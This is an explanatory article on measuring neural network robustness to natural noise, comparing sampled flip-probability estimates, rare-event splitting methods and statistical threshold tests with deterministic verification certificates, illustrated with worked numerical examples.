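# Formal verification and certified robustness of neural networks as sources of high-dimensional robustness guarantees

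## What is robustness to natural perturbations, and why was formal verification proposed as a help?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, the list has 784 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. For a weather forecast, it may have ten, such as temperature and humidity. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled examples. A classifier is robust to the extent that its label stays the same when the numbers change slightly. Sometimes an attacker chooses the change to cause an error. Often the change is accidental, caused by noisy sensors, drifting instruments, fog or camera shake. These accidental changes are called natural perturbations.

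Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For neural networks, the property has usually been that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a given prediction, and a proof of this is called a certificate. Researchers developed certificates mainly with attackers in mind. In 2022, Scher and Trügler suggested using formal methods for accidental changes as well. They estimated how likely such a change is to alter a prediction by trying random changes, but they expected this approach to fail when inputs have many dimensions, that is, consist of many numbers. They thought formal methods might instead prove an upper limit on the probability.

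### Three questions about a changed input

A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to an input x. The perturbation set contains the changed versions of x under consideration, typically all inputs within a fixed distance of x. The worst-case question is whether any input in this set gets a different label from x. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and one is enough to make the answer yes, however improbable it is. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists two variants of the question, and their answers also depend on one extreme input. One variant is how far the nearest adversarial example is from x, and the other is which input in the set gives the highest loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

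How often a random change alters the label depends on the perturbation distribution, which gives the probability of each possible change to x. The flip probability P is the probability that a change drawn from this distribution alters the label. If P is 0.001, about one in a thousand noisy measurements of the same object gets a label other than f(x).

Accuracy on shifted data is a separate measure, the share of labels a network still predicts correctly after a whole test set has been degraded. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one such test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The resulting error rates are averages over many pictures, so they don't give the probability of error on the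 particular picture a user has.

A perfectly stable classifier can also be inaccurate. One that returns "cat" for every input has a flip probability of zero everywhere but is right only about cats. Definitions of robustness differ on whether the label must be correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, counts a perturbed input as a success when it receives the true label, whereas Zhao counts it when it receives the same label as the unperturbed input. The two counts agree if the original prediction was correct. Below, P always refers to a change from the original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

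The term "flip probability" goes back to Hendrycks and Dietterich, who used it for a second benchmark, ImageNet-P. The benchmark consists of short sequences in which a picture slides, tilts, brightens or grows in small steps, with no attacker involved. When the steps changed the picture's scale, ResNet-18, a common image network, changed its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This flip probability is an average over pictures, whereas P is defined for a single input and its own noise.

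The worst case and the flip probability P are only loosely related. If a proof rules out adversarial examples in a region S around x, then P is at most the probability that a perturbation lands outside S. But the existence of an adversarial example implies almost nothing about P, since random noise may practically never reach it. Which quantity matters depends on who or what causes the perturbation. Zhao ties the worst case to security and the probability to safety, where engineers generally require a failure rate below an acceptable threshold rather than zero. A small P does not protect against an attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random. Research has focused heavily on attacks, and *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) describes results on naturally occurring perturbations as much scarcer.

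### Measuring the size of a change

Most worst-case guarantees hold within some distance of x, usually the L2 or L∞ distance. Suppose a picture has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.1. If instead one pixel changes by 0.2 and the other three stay the same, the L2 distance is still 0.2, but the L∞ distance doubles to 0.2. A limit on L∞ therefore allows a faint change to every pixel at once, while a limit on L2 allows a strong change to one pixel or a faint change spread over many.

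The gap between the L∞ and L2 distances widens with the number of pixels. If every one of d inputs changes by 0.1, the L∞ distance stays at 0.1, but the L2 distance is 0.1 × √d. That is 2.8 for a picture of 784 pixels and about 39 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 784 pixels also nearly always has an L2 length close to 2.8, while its largest single change is typically about 0.33. A radius that seems large for four pixels may therefore exclude practically all the noise that a camera produces.

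Gaussian noise has no maximum size either, so a definition that limits the size of random changes excludes some of it. Zhao restricts the changes to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x, and Zhang and colleagues define their measure on such a ball too. Scher and Trügler set no such limit.

### Scher and Trügler's real-world-robustness

The method starts with a probability density p(x′ | x) over changes x′, where the perturbed input is x + x′. The density may differ from one input to the next. For example, a temperature sensor may be noisier in hot weather than in cold, and noise cannot push a percentage above 100. For numerical inputs, the simplest choice is a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix also describes which errors tend to occur together. For categorical inputs, the proposed model is a table of transition probabilities between categories.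 Someone who knows the application has to supply these distributions, and the accuracy of the resulting P depends on them.

Next comes an indicator function L(x, x′), which equals 1 if f(x + x′) differs from f(x) and 0 if the label stays the same. The flip probability is the total probability of the changes for which L is 1:

P = ∫ L(x, x′) p(x′ | x) dx′

with the integral running over the whole input space. Scher and Trügler call 1 − P the "real-world-robustness" of the prediction. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.98 means that the label survives 98% of the perturbations expected for that particular input. For regression, where the output is a number, they count the output as changed once it moves by more than a chosen threshold.

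Equation 3 in their paper divides this integral by the integral of L alone. That denominator is the volume of the region where the label differs, so the quotient is the average density over the region, which is not a probability. For a classifier with a single straight boundary, the region is infinitely large and the quotient would be zero. The denominator looks like a slip in the notation, because their sampling procedure estimates the numerator and the exact solutions in their appendix integrate the density without dividing.

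To estimate P by sampling, one draws many random changes from the density, runs the classifier on each perturbed input and computes the fraction whose label differs from f(x). This fraction converges to P as the number of draws grows. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any black-box classifier.

### Why the nearest adversarial example does not give P

Scher and Trügler spend much of their paper arguing against measuring a prediction's robustness by the distance from x to the closest input with a different label. Others had proposed this distance as a general-purpose robustness score.

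If the decision boundary (the surface on which the label changes) is flat, and the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in all directions and for all inputs, then an input's distance from the boundary determines the probability P that noise flips its label. For an input x at distance r, P is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r/σ. This is 15.9% at r = σ, 2.3% at 2σ and about 0.13% at 3σ. Inputs farther from the boundary are therefore always less likely to flip.

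When the decision boundary is bent, the distance to the nearest adversarial example no longer determines P, the probability that noise changes the label. One of the cases that Scher and Trügler solve exactly is a corner, where the classifier returns label 1 only if both of two inputs exceed their thresholds, as a small decision tree might. A point inside the corner, at distance σ from one wall and 5σ from the other, keeps its label with probability 0.841, so P is about 16%. If the point is instead at distance σ from both walls, the nearest adversarial example is just as far away, but the point keeps its label only if the noise crosses neither wall. The probability of that is 0.841² = 0.708, so P rises to 29%. The discrepancy grows with the number of dimensions. With a hundred inputs and a wall at distance 3σ for each of them, P is 12.6%, compared with 0.13% for a single wall at the same distance.

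Even where the boundary is straight, a point's distance from it may not determine P, because P also depends on how much the noise varies in each direction. If a point lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the boundary and 2 along it, P is 2.3%. Swapping the two standard deviations raises P to 31%, though the distance is still 1.

Scher and Trügler consider repairing the shortcut by using the probability density at the nearest adversarial example instead of its distance. They find that this works for the turned noise but fails for bent boundaries. The two points in the corner have nearest adversarial examples of the same density, but their flip probabilities differ by nearly a factor of two, because the density at one point doesn't measure how much of the surrounding space also has the other label. A prediction can be fragile because a small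 region of likely changes flips it, or because a very large region of individually unlikely changes does.

The two kinds of robustness can still be related across whole classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks that other researchers had already bypassed. Its flip probability on small pictures was 41% lower in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models and found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case inputs found by an attack, raised both worst-case and probabilistic robustness in most cases. Training aimed at probabilistic robustness did not do the same for worst-case robustness. Such a tendency across models is not enough to tell a user whether to trust one prediction, and Scher and Trügler's experiments concern individual predictions.

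### The experiments

They began with two small public datasets, Iris and Ionosphere. Iris records four measurements of flowers. They kept two of its three species and trained a random forest of ten decision trees, which vote on the species. Ionosphere consists of radar measurements. They dropped two categorical inputs, leaving 32 continuous ones, and trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. They drew the perturbations from normal distributions with invented covariance matrices at several overall scales. Some matrices gave every input equal, independent noise, and others were random. For every test point, they drew 10,000 samples to estimate P and used existing attack or search algorithms to find a nearby adversarial example.

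The two measures ranked the test points somewhat differently. This undermines the shortcut more than an imperfect correlation would, because no rescaling can convert distance into real-world-robustness. The distributions also differed. Many points had a real-world-robustness close to 1, since extra distance hardly changes P for a point already far from the boundary. The correlation between the measures was highest at a noise scale determined by the classifier, and there is no reason for the actual noise in an application to match that scale. The sampling was repeated 20 times as a check, and every pair of runs correlated above 0.999.

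The noise in these tests was invented, so their third experiment, on predicting fog at Graz airport in Austria, is more telling. The inputs were 10 weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the observed visibility came from the Austrian weather service's local station. The experiment used hourly data for 2022, with the year divided into blocks of weeks for training, validation and testing because neighbouring hours are too similar for a random split. Besides its best guess, ERA5 supplies an ensemble of ten alternative reconstructions for each time step. Scher and Trügler computed a separate covariance matrix for each test point from the spread of the ensemble, so the noise varied from hour to hour, as their definition allows. Their classifier was a two-layer neural network trained only on the best guesses.

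For many hours the real-world-robustness was almost 1, so the uncertainty of the weather data hardly mattered to the prediction. It was lower for some hours but never below 0.5, so no prediction was more likely than not to change. Scher and Trügler point out that a good classifier does not guarantee this minimum. A straight boundary would guarantee it under symmetric noise, because at least half of the probability would lie on the input's own side. Robustness can fall below 0.5 only if the boundary bends. For example, a point only 0.1σ inside both walls of the corner above keeps its label 29% of the time. The noise model also deserves some caution, because ten ensemble members can differ from their mean in at most nine independent directions. A plain covariance matrix computed from them therefore contains no noise in at least one direction of a ten-dimensional input.

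### The proposal

All three problems are small. The largest has 32 inputs, where even a tiny photograph has hundreds. Scher and Trügler held that sampling is bound to fail for inputs of high dimension because of the curse of dimensionality, the explosive growth of a space with the number of its dimensions. A grid with ten steps along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 10³² in 32. To explore the whole neighbourhood of an input, they argued, one would need an unfeasible number of samples. (Whether an estimate of P requires exploring the whole neighbourhood is open to doubt.)

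In formal verification, a program called a verifier searches for a proof that covers a whole region of inputs, instead of trying inputs one at a time. It can start from a description of the region, such as a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and derive what the network can return anywhere inside it. The usual goal is to show that f(x + x′) = f(x) for every change x′ in a perturbation set. This either holds or fails, and a single adversarial example in the set is enough to make it fail. Scher and Trügler saw this as conflicting with their own approach, which assigns probabilities to changes and sets no hard limit on which changes are possible.

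They therefore proposed fixing a perturbation distribution and a threshold t, then trying to prove that P ≤ t, where P is the probability that a perturbation flips the label, instead of proving that no perturbation in a region does. This would allow adversarial examples to exist as long as their combined probability was at most t. Such a proof would be stronger than an estimate from samples, because the samples might be unrepresentative. Like any statement about P, it would still depend on the assumed distribution.

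They present this in a few sentences as an interesting line of research, but offer no method and do not discuss how much computation such a proof would require. For general high-dimensional problems, they write in their conclusion, "we cannot offer any solution yet". The idea was also less new than their wording implies. Weng and colleagues had already published PROVEN, a method that derives probabilistic guarantees from bounds on a network's output, in 2019.

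There are other ideas besides formal verification. One is to model the noise only along the few directions in which the data vary most, but this fails for white noise, which spreads equally over all directions. Another is to collect several adversarial examples, instead of only the nearest one, and use them to find the directions that matter. A third is to compare the direction in which the network's output changes fastest with the direction in which noise is most likely, and treat a close match as a sign of fragility. Scher and Trügler considered this third idea more an extension of adversarial robustness than a way to find P.

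A few months later, Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, renamed "real-world-robustness" to "probabilistic robustness" and computed it without sampling for classifiers built from decision trees. Each node of a tree compares one input with a threshold, so the thresholds together divide the input space into rectangular boxes, and the label is constant within each box. Their method labels every box, integrates the noise density over each box that has the same label as x, and adds the results to get 1 − P. Standard numerical routines do the integration for normally distributed noise. Because this method gives the value itself, the bounds that Scher and Trügler had hoped for are unnecessary for these classifiers.

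The number of boxes limits the method, because it is the product, over all inputs, of the number of thresholds plus one. With three thresholds per input, ten inputs give about a million boxes and 25 inputs give about 10¹⁵. In tests on pictures of handwritten digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, a forest of five shallow trees produced between 5,736 and 48,128 boxes, and one prediction took between 2.5 and 15.5 minutes. Schweimer and Scher cut this to between 1 and 99 seconds by ignoring boxes outside a region holding 99% of the noise, which introduced an error of at most one percentage point. They tested single trees with up to 100 inputs, where sampling with a million draws still agreed closely with the box method. Large forests with many inputs exceeded the available storage. The method needs decision boundaries in the form of thresholds, which a neural network does not provide, and Schweimer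 and Scher left neural networks to future research.

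## Does sampling fail when inputs have many dimensions?

Sampling can estimate the flip probability P, the quantity Scher and Trügler wanted to know, even when inputs have many dimensions. The error of the estimate depends on the number of draws and on P, not on the number of input dimensions. Scher and Trügler looked to formal verification because they mistakenly expected sampling to fail in high dimensions. Sampling's limits come mostly from very rare flips and from uncertainty about the perturbation distribution.

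### The error of a sampled estimate

Each draw counts as 1 if the label flips and as 0 if it does not, so its mean is P and its variance is P(1 − P). The estimate is the average of n independent results. Their variances add up to nP(1 − P), and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves P(1 − P)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root:

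standard error = √(P(1 − P)/n)

With P = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.002, both for the ten weather variables of the fog classifier and for the 150,528 values of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Each draw does require more computation when there are more inputs, because the computer has to generate more noise and usually run a larger network, but the amount of computation does not grow exponentially.

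In Scher and Trügler's convergence check, repeated runs correlated almost perfectly even on Ionosphere, which has 32 inputs. This fits the formula, but the check is lenient. With 10,000 draws per test point, the standard error is at most 0.005, so repeats will correlate this well whenever robustness varies by 0.1 or 0.2 between test points. The check would not reveal a poor estimate for a point with P = 0.00001, because most repeats would find no flips.

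### Where the premise holds

Sampling cannot establish a worst case, because showing that no input in a region flips the label requires checking the whole region. Even a grid with ten points per axis, or 10^d points in d dimensions, would leave gaps. Random draws also leave gaps. Suppose the perturbation set is a ball and all the flips lie in a smaller ball of half its radius. The smaller ball fills 2^−d of the volume, which is a quarter for two inputs but about 10^−236 for a 784-pixel image. For the image, any feasible number of uniform draws would almost certainly miss the smaller ball, though an attack that follows the network's gradients might still find it.

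If the perturbations are uniform, the same small ball adds only 10^−236 to P, so missing it makes no practical difference to the estimate. Estimating P therefore does not require "exploring the whole neighbourhood". Scher and Trügler carried that requirement over from the worst-case question.

### Rare flips

A standard error of 0.002 is small relative to P = 0.05, but it makes the estimate useless if P is one in a million. For small P, the standard error after n draws is about 1/√(nP) as a fraction of P, so an estimate accurate to 10% takes about 100/P draws, or 100 million when P is one in a million.

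An upper bound on P takes fewer draws. If the flip probability is P, n independent draws all leave the label unchanged with probability (1 − P)^n. If no draw flips the label, we can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of P that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − P)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. After 10,000 draws without a flip, P is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a flip, and a single flip among them raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes only about three times as many draws, because the 3 becomes 9.2.

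In practice, the smallest P one can certify depends on the network's speed. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.003 seconds per draw for large image classifiers on a graphics processor. At that speed, 3 million draws for a single image take two and a half hours, and the 3 billion needed to certify a P of one in a billion take about 104 days.

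Sampling can also fail when inputs have few dimensions. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) tested a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, because the violations were too rare.

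### The choice of distribution

More inputs do make the perturbation distribution harder to specify. For d inputs, the covariance matrix of a normal distribution has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 55 for ten inputs, 307,720 for 784 and about 11 billion for 150,528. Nobody can measure that many entries individually, so for images the distribution has to come from a simpler model of the noise. Sampling doesn't need a formula for the density, only a program that imitates the sensor and returns perturbed inputs.

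Sampling can give a badly wrong result if the noise model is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "day" if the average of its 150,528 values exceeds 0.5, and a picture has an average of 0.52. The noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.00026 and the label practically never flips. If the error comes from the exposure and shifts all values together, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the label flips with probability 42%. Each value on its own is equally noisy in both cases. Scher and Trügler saw a milder effect on real data. Replacing independent noise with randomly correlated noise hardly affected robustness on the Ionosphere dataset but clearly changed it on Iris.

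The statistical confidence applies only to the distance between the estimate and the value of P under the distribution that the program sampled. More samples bring the estimate closer to that value but do not correct such mistakes.

### Multi-level splitting

For very small P there are methods that reach the flips in stages instead of waiting for them. Webb and colleagues adapted one of these, multi-level splitting, which physicists first used in 1951 to estimate how many particles get through a barrier. It needs a score for how close an input is to flipping. They used the network's highest output for any other label minus its output for the original label, which is negative while the label holds and reaches 0 when it flips. The method then works as follows:

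1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. The acceptance rule is chosen so that the copies spread out according to the original distribution, restricted to inputs above the level.
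5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level, until the level reaches 0.

The probability of a flip, P, is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on. Each factor is about 0.1 and easy to estimate. If P is 10^−9, nine levels are enough. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the settings Webb and colleagues used for the collision network, the estimate takes about 80 million runs of the network. If the random steps mixed the copies perfectly, the error would be about 9% of P. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion draws to get the same error.

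When no flips exist, the level would keep rising forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. A result of zero does not prove that flips are impossible.

On the collision network, splitting found a violation for all 172 properties, including the 8 that plain sampling had missed, and returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, while the 10 billion draws of plain sampling took 3 minutes. The two methods' estimates agreed closely wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. They also agreed on a DenseNet, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and plain sampling took about an hour.

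The number of random steps needed, M, still depends on dimension. On handwritten digits (784 inputs), 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures (3,072 inputs), Webb and colleagues needed more steps for comparable results and tried up to 2,000. This increase is moderate, far smaller than 10^d growth. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also rates splitting as better suited to large dimensions than methods that fit an explicit probability distribution to the failures.

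The guarantee is weaker than that of plain sampling. The estimate is unbiased if each stage starts from perfect samples, but a finite number of random steps only approximates them. Repeating the run doesn't always reveal the resulting error. If the flips lie in a small pocket surrounded by low scores, the copies may move towards higher scores elsewhere every time, and the runs will give similar estimates that are all too low.

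*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test of whether P lies below a critical value. The test can keep as few as two perturbed inputs. At each iteration it discards the lower-scoring one and replaces it with a copy of the other, moved by t random steps. Each replacement multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.6 on average. If 167 iterations pass without a flip, the test declares P to be below 10^−30, with at most a 1% chance of doing so wrongly. With t = 40, this takes fewer than 7,000 runs of the network. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/P, whereas for plain sampling it grows with 1/P.

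The 1% figure holds for any number of inputs kept, even two, but only if every replacement is an independent draw from the region above the level. Replacements made by random steps meet this condition only in the limit of a large number of steps, t. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with t, but this does not establish whether 40 steps are enough for a given network.

Their comparison on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, doesn't settle the question. With the critical value set at 10^−50, the test certified all 107 cases that a complete verifier had proven, but also 9 that the verifier had refuted. Tit and colleagues conclude that the critical value was still too high, which would mean the violations are real but so improbable that random perturbations would almost never cause them. The test's random steps may also have failed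 to reach the violations. The test gave the same answers in ten repeats, but we would expect that under either explanation.

They then ran the test on ImageNet photographs with a critical value of 10^−15 and t = 20. For ResNet50, it certified 81 of 100 photographs against uniform noise of up to 0.02 per value and 59 against noise of up to 0.06. The average number of network calls per photograph was between 1,160 and 1,537. No one can check these results by plain sampling because it would take more than 10^15 draws.

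### Testing a threshold with PROVERO

Baluta and colleagues kept plain sampling and its firm guarantees, but reduced the number of draws by testing whether P is below a threshold θ instead of estimating P. Their tool, PROVERO, takes a permitted error probability δ and a tolerance η. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns yes if P ≤ θ and no if P > θ + η. There is no guarantee when P is between these two values. The guarantees hold for any classifier with a finite number of draws, and they do not depend on the input dimension.

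The simple way to meet these conditions is to take 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws and compare the observed fraction with the threshold. For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this takes more than 55 million draws. Most of them are unnecessary if P is far from θ, so PROVERO runs easier tests first. On the lower side, it starts by distinguishing P = 0 from P ≥ θ. This test takes 2 ln(1/δ)/θ draws and succeeds only if none of them flips, which is the 3/n rule with a constant twice as large. On the upper side, it starts by distinguishing θ + η from 1. If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves the intervals towards θ and tries again. It divides δ among the tests so that their combined chance of error is at most δ. For θ = 0.1 and a true P of 0.3, it needs 4,246 draws instead of 55 million.

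Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to 33 networks for handwritten digits and five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. It reached an answer in more than 95% of the digit cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per image, and 98% of the ImageNet cases, with a limit of 33 minutes. ERAN, a deterministic verifier used for comparison, ran out of time on all five ImageNet classifiers. For digits, PROVERO took about 80,000 samples on average with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. The tolerance η is ten times the threshold θ here, so a yes only supports P ≤ 0.0011. For the ImageNet classifiers, it took around 650,000 samples with both values at 0.001.

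These results show that sampling works for large networks with high-dimensional inputs, but they do not show that the classifiers withstand ordinary noise. The largest perturbations on ImageNet had an L2 length of 14/255, or 0.055. Spread over 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that length typically changes each value by 0.00014, far less than the 0.0039 between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

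Baluta and colleagues also used PROVERO to find the largest radius at which fewer than about one in a thousand uniform perturbations flip the label. Across 25 pictures per network, this radius correlated at 0.86 on average with the distance at which PGD, a standard attack, first succeeded. The correlation was only 0.58 for Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet classifiers. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore often a fair but not reliable guide to which pictures are fragile under uniform noise.

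### Rotations, blur and colour changes with PRoA

Natural perturbations of a picture rarely alter each pixel independently. When a camera tilts, every pixel changes, but one number, the angle, describes the change. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) calls such changes functional perturbations and estimates their effect by drawing the parameters at random, transforming the picture and running the classifier. This requires specifying a distribution over only one or a few parameters, however many pixels the picture has.

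PRoA keeps drawing samples until there is enough evidence to decide whether the failure probability is below a tolerance, 5% in the experiments. Stopping when the evidence looks good enough would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because checking after every draw creates many chances for error. PRoA therefore uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds for finite samples and remains valid when the decision to stop depends on the results so far. At 99.99% confidence and 10,000 draws, its margin of error is 0.031, compared with 0.022 for the ordinary inequality with the number of draws fixed beforehand.

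The margin does not narrow when failures are rare, so PRoA requires many draws when P is small. Even if no draw fails, certifying a failure probability below 5% at this confidence takes about 3,800 draws, compared with 180 for a fixed plan based on (1 − P)^n. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the figures are about 10 million and 9,200. PRoA is also conservative because it counts a draw as safe only if no label's probability has moved by half the gap between the top two, although larger shifts often leave the prediction unchanged.

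On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend tested 1,000 pictures with three versions of ResNet18. For rotations of up to 35 degrees either way, PRoA certified 32.0% of pictures for the normally trained version at 99.99% confidence. Lowering the permitted error probability to 10^−30 reduced this only to 30.3%. The same network classified 76.8% of pictures correctly under random rotations, but this average hides many pictures that it usually classifies correctly and still gets wrong more than one time in twenty.

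The PRoA paper also tested four ImageNet classifiers on 500 pictures. For ResNetV2-50 under rotation, PRoA certified 57.8% of the pictures at 99.99% confidence. By the paper's definition, a certified picture has a failure probability below 5%, although its text describes these pictures as the ones likely to fail. At a stricter confidence level, the certified share was 86% for changes in colour saturation and 17% for blur. In the runs with reported sample counts, PRoA used an average of 2,420 to 9,950 samples per picture and took 4 to 71 seconds.

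All these shares depend on how often each angle or degree of blur occurs. A camera on a bumpy road tilts by two degrees far more often than by 35, so a failure rate computed with all angles equally likely could be far too high for that camera. When only one parameter varies, an engineer can record the actual angles and sample from those.

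## What does a deterministic certificate guarantee, and how is it computed?

A deterministic certificate proves that no input in a stated perturbation set changes a network's prediction, which sampling cannot do. The proof uses no random draws, so it needs no confidence level, but it covers only inputs in that set. To compute a certificate, a verifier bounds the network's outputs over the whole set at once.

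### Local robustness

A classification network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Take an input x₀ with predicted label p, and a perturbation set S around it. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every x in S and every other label c,

f_p(x) − f_c(x) > 0

where f_p(x) is the score of label p. The difference is the margin of p over c. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, turn this condition into a minimisation problem: find the smallest margin over S for each rival label, and check that all these minima are positive. With ten labels, there are nine minimisations. A verifier does not need the exact minimum, since any lower bound above zero proves the same thing.

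For an L∞ radius, S is a box that gives each pixel its own lower and upper limit. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a car with a radius of 8/255. The limits on the pixels are the precondition and the label "car" is the postcondition, as in a specification for an ordinary program. A feed-forward network is easier to verify than most programs in one respect, because it has no loops that need extra conditions written by hand.

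The guarantee is local. Each photograph needs its own proof, which holds only within S. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 784 pixels stays within an L∞ radius of 0.1 with a probability of about 10^−130, so a certificate for that radius puts practically no limit on P.

As with P, definitions differ on whether the prediction must be correct. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) defines robustness relative to the label the network gives x₀, whereas Li and colleagues use the true label. Certified accuracy counts only test inputs that have both a correct prediction and a certificate.

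### Proven, violated or unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input in S that gets a different label, and anyone can check it by running the network once. "Proven" means no counterexample exists, which is much harder for an outsider to check. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a violation. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. SobolBox, which entered an annual competition for verifiers in 2026, is unsound by design. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones by local search, and can answer "proven" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Outputs it missed may lie outside that range, so its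 developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition awarded 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer, such as a false proof. If two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

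Li and colleagues define soundness more weakly for probabilistic certificates, allowing a method to certify a non-robust input with a small fixed probability, such as 0.1%. Randomized smoothing is the main example of a probabilistic method. The methods below are deterministic and, in theory, never certify a non-robust input.

### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and it is the most common nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle.

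h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 3.5 − h1 − h2

Let y be the margin of the predicted label over the only other label. The original input is (0, 0), where y = 3.5, and the perturbation set lets each coordinate vary between −1 and 1. We want to prove that y stays positive throughout this set.

It does. The smallest value of y is 1.5, which it takes along the whole edge x1 = 1. For example, at (1, 1) h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, and at (1, 0) both are 1. With two ReLUs, one can see this by trying a few cases, but a real network has thousands, so verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute.

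### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. If x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the endpoints shows that h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2]. Subtracting the largest possible values of h1 and h2 from 3.5 gives y ≥ −0.5, and subtracting the smallest gives y ≤ 3.5.

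The result is undecided because the true minimum could be positive, or there could be a counterexample with y = −0.5. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses this situation to show why interval arithmetic alone is incomplete. It can neither prove nor refute the property when the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is not.

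The bound is too low because interval propagation doesn't track how h1 and h2 depend on each other. Reaching h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1, so they can never both be 2. But the bound includes that combination because, after the first layer, it is computed from the separate ranges of h1 and h2 and not from the inputs. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the bounds usually become useless unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

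Interval propagation is fast. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. If the inputs form a box with centre m and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing both for every layer takes about twice as much work as an ordinary run of the network.

### Linear relaxations: CROWN and DeepPoly

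The lost dependence on x2 can be kept by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. A weighted sum is already linear. ReLU is not, but between −2 and 2 its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints (−2, 0) and (2, 2):

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

Applying this to both hidden neurons gives

y ≥ 3.5 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 1.5 − x1

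The two x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at least 0.5, which proves the property. The bound is still below the true minimum of 1.5, but a verifier only has to show that y exceeds zero.

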